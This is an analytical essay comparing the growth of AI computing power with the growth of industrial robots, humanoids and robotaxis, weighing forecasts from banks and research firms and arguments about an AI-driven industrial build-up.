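Doubling time can depend even more on what is measured than on the type of machine. At the rates of the first half of 2026, the number of drones registered in China would double in 11 months, but their flight hours would take nine years to double. Registrations probably grew so fast because of police enforcement.

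### Doubling times of computing

AI computing power is usually measured in *H100 equivalents*. One H100 equivalent is the performance of a single H100, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI, the research organisation that made this count, estimates that total AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that the amount installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*).

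| | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing power, 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Newly installed AI computing power, 2025 | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Largest AI data centre, newer estimate | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| Length of software task that AI can do, since 2024 | about 10 times | 3.6 months |

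The supercomputer figure comes from Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The newer one, quoted in *Largest AI Data Center*, is based on only ten observations, so the two may not really differ. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the same 3.3 times a year for all AI chips since 2022. Epoch AI gives 4 to 6 times a year for training.

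The last row measures ability. METR paid people to do software tasks and recorded how long successful attempts took. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its *time horizon*. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from three times before 2024. METR's January 2026 update gave an even shorter doubling time of 89 days. METR has since warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by spring 2026, so nobody knows whether that pace has continued.

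### Why these numbers don't belong on one scale

The time horizon grew fastest of these quantities, but it measures the length of task a model completes half the time, rather than counting anything physical. A robotaxi fleet that doubles in size can carry about twice as many passengers, whereas a model whose time horizon doubles doesn't do twice the work. METR's tasks also involve software, so a longer horizon is little evidence of whether a robot can pick up a wet bag.

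About two thirds of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, because the stock had roughly tripled in a year. For industrial robots, the share was 12%. If robot makers immediately doubled their output, the stock would grow by about 21% in the following year instead of 9%, and it would still take several years to double.

The stocks of robots and computing power are measured in different units. A robot installed in 2025 counts as one robot, as it would have in 2013, but a new AI chip counts as several older ones. Epoch AI says OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power grew about fourfold a year because the hardware also became more efficient. Most of OpenAI's growth was therefore physical expansion, which can be compared with building robots.

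These problems are too small to close the gap. The IFR's forecasts imply a stock of about 6.8 million industrial robots at the end of 2029, after subtracting the roughly 1.2 million installed from 2014 to 2017. That is a third more than in 2025. If AI computing power kept tripling every year, it would grow 81-fold over the same four years. It may not grow that fast, but there are already about three H100 equivalents for every industrial robot, and a single graphics card can run a model such as π0. A shortage of computing is therefore unlikely to keep AI from directing robot arms.

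### When humanoids would outsell robot arms

Humanoid makers shipped about 38,000 robots in the first nine months of 2026. If they shipped as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total would be about 55,000. The table shows how that total would grow at three rates. For industrial robots, it uses the IFR's forecasts of installations in 2026 and 2029, and the figures for other years are based on constant growth of 7.2% a year.

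| Thousands a year | Industrial robots | Humanoids, tripling | Humanoids, doubling | Humanoids, +50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 655 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 2027 | 702 | 165 | 110 | 83 |
| 2028 | 752 | 495 | 220 | 124 |
| 2029 | 806 | 1,485 | 440 | 186 |
| 2030 | 864 | 4,455 | 880 | 278 |
| 2034 | 1,139 | – | – | 1,410 |

Humanoids overtake in 2029 if shipments triple each year, in 2030 if they double, and in 2034 if they grow by 50%. Slightly fewer shipments in 2026 would push the 2030 date to 2031.

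Even if humanoids overtook robot arms in yearly sales, there would still be far fewer of them in total. If shipments tripled every year, makers would have shipped about 2.2 million humanoids by the end of 2029, a third of the number of robot arms then in use, and many of the early ones would no longer work. The comparison also ignores what the machines do, so a dancing robot counts the same as a welding arm.

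### Forecasts and the people who make them

| Forecaster | Forecast | Basis given | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 806,000 industrial robots installed in 2029 | Ageing populations, relocation of factories, cheaper integration | Robot industry's trade body |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 50,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 | Shipments so far; pilots turning into larger orders | Sells research to technology companies |
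| IDC | Over 510,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 | Better hardware, more uses, rental models | Sells research and advice |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in 2030 | Falling cost of parts | Investment bank |
| Goldman Sachs | 1 million robotaxis in 2030, 6 million in 2035 | Falling cost per mile; outlooks for individual companies | Investment bank that rates some of the companies |

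Counterpoint Research's forecast is the most likely to come true because it extends only a few months past its publication in August. To reach it, makers need to ship 12,000 humanoids in the fourth quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

Bank of America's forecast starts too high, at 90,000 humanoids in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Reaching that number would require 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. The bank expects the cost of a Chinese humanoid's parts to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 by 2030. Cheaper robots would surely sell better, but sales also depend on whether the robots can do the job. IDC's lower forecast requires growth of about 75% a year from 55,000, well below the current pace.

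Robotaxi forecasts differ more. In *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects the cost per mile in the United States to fall below $1 by 2035 as cars get cheaper and each remote operator supervises more of them. The fleet would have to nearly triple every year from autumn 2026 to reach a million robotaxis in 2030. If it only kept doubling each year, it would reach about 220,000 at the end of 2030.

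Boston Consulting Group's *Here at Last* (2026) forecasts 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis in 2035, far fewer than Goldman Sachs's 6 million. Counterpoint Research's *Global robotaxi L4 vehicle sales market to reach $54 billion by 2035* (2026) forecasts sales of 1.3 million robotaxis in 2035, which is one year's sales rather than the total fleet. Counterpoint Research presumably also expects a smaller fleet than Goldman Sachs does, because growing from 1 million to 6 million at a constant percentage rate would require adding about 1.8 million cars in the last year.

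Goldman Sachs has revised its forecasts both up and down. Its *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* implied a few million robotaxis worldwide by 2030 and reported that automation had come more slowly than the bank predicted in 2022. But for the United States, the bank has raised its 2030 revenue forecast from $7 billion to $19 billion. Its *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* paired the $7 billion forecast with a fleet of 35,000 cars.

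The bank also has a reason to be optimistic. The Miami Herald reports that the bank's analysts recommended buying WeRide's shares and expected the company's fleet to grow from 2,800 cars in 2026 to 415,000 by 2032. In the same note, they predicted 14,000 robotaxis in China in 2026, but the three largest Chinese companies had at most about 7,000 there that autumn. The IFR has an interest in high forecasts too, but its forecast for 2025 was slightly too low.

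### The case for a much faster build-up

All these forecasters assume that people run the economy. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI could remove the limit human labour places on growth. Today, building twice as many factories makes little sense if nobody can staff them. But a factory that makes capable robots is also making workers, so its output can go into more factories and more robots.

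*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using official American *input-output tables*, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The calculation replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which are products of industries in the same tables. It then finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest their output, using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann. By this estimate, physical output would double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

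These speeds apply to an economy that is already fully automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. Robot production would rise much faster, to tens of millions of robots within a few years.

The calculation holds only if AI that can do all of people's thinking can also do their physical work. Binder argues that remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and real-time control, and that remotely operated machines have done skilled work since the 1940s. That record is decent evidence that hardware can do many tasks, but weaker evidence that it can do them cheaply for years. Humanoid hands that wear out in weeks are a problem for the argument, though Binder expects simpler grippers and arms to do much of the work.

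AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, describes a similar build-up. In it, superintelligent AI directs human workers as they convert existing factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The scenario has this robot economy doubling about once a year, based partly on the comparison that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't reproduce itself, because it doesn't make presses, buildings or steel.

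### How many robots car factories could make

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, bases an estimate on the weight of the world's cars:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot = about 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for losses in converting the factories. Todd rounds the result to a billion and thinks it might take under five years, but warns that a missing part could delay everything. Without car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year.

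Weight is probably the wrong basis for estimating how many robots converted car factories could make. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* points out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, and assembling those takes time and space however little they weigh. Denain and Rivière instead compare output per square foot of factory. A car factory makes about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, and they estimate that Agility Robotics' factory would make 0.09 humanoids per square foot at 60% of its target output. On that basis, a converted factory would make roughly one robot for every car it used to make, and the world's car plants would make about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

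Tesla's plans fit Todd's estimate better. According to WardsAuto, the company is ending production of its Model S and Model X and converting some of that capacity in California to make up to 1 million Optimus robots. Tesla previously said it could make 100,000 of those two models a year, so it seems to hope to make about ten robots for every car it could have made. That is a target, though, and Agility's factory currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year against a target of 10,000.

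Another objection in the same comments, that a billion robots a year would need ten times today's lithium production, looks weaker. If each robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a billion of them need 2 billion kilowatt-hours of battery capacity, which is about what the world already makes in a year. Using that much for robots would still divert a huge amount from electric cars.

### Testing a million robots a month

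Industry can clearly make complex products at the rate AI 2027 gives for robots, which is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made roughly 16 million drones in 2025. At 80 kilograms each, 12 million robots would weigh less than 1% as much as the cars made in a year.

The timing is much harder to achieve. Factories made humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and output would have to grow more than ninefold each year to reach 12 million a year by the end of 2028. In the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected, American tank production grew 4.5-fold a year and synthetic rubber production grew 4.7-fold.

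The scenario's robots may not all be humanoids. If robot arms count as well, production starts at about 720,000 a year and would need to slightly more than triple each year. That is still very fast, but American fighter-plane production grew almost as fast during the Second World War, multiplying by 2.8 a year.

Denain and Rivière consider a surge in demand at the end of 2027, with humans managing the response. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. AI 2027's figure is between 10 and 15 million a year, but two years earlier. Its defenders can reply that superintelligent managers would increase production faster than wartime planners did. No historical case can test that claim, and Todd's own guess for the speed-up ranges from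 2 to 10 times.

### What could hold production back

**Factories.** A new plant takes 6 to 9 months to build at best in China and at least two years in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about as much floor space as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The largest data centres also take almost two years to build (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), so construction time alone doesn't explain why computing grows faster than robots. Stronger demand for chips and improvements in each new generation of chips probably explain more.

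Today's supply of precision gearboxes would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other machines used them. The tripling path in the earlier table reaches that limit in 2028. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output 10 to 30 times if demand surged, because making gearboxes doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chipmaking does.

Building more factories won't help if the robots don't work well enough, and developers have far less training data than they think they need. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid with all the necessary abilities and 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Starting from the 56,000 humanoids shipped so far, the number would have to double every 11 to 22 months. Even on this sceptical view, once a good enough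 prototype exists, humanoids would multiply several times faster than robot arms do now.

**Demand.** Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of non-stop work. At 40% of human pace it would take 15 weeks, still an excellent investment. But this is true only if the robot needs no helper and rarely breaks, and today's humanoids don't meet those conditions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted by Fortune (2026), calls Elon Musk's vision of household robots "pure fantasy thinking", but he expects successful robots to have wheels, so his objection is more to legs than to large numbers of robots.

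Rules slow robotaxis more than factory robots, because every new city may need its own approval. China's freeze on new permits after the Wuhan stoppage lasted more than three months, and a Pony.ai executive told Global Times that strict data rules in places such as the European Union raise the cost of entry. Binder argues that production would move to wherever governments allow it, and that countries which refused would fall behind. That argument holds for robots inside factories, whose products can be shipped anywhere, but a permit to run robotaxis in Shenzhen doesn't allow a company to run them in Madrid.
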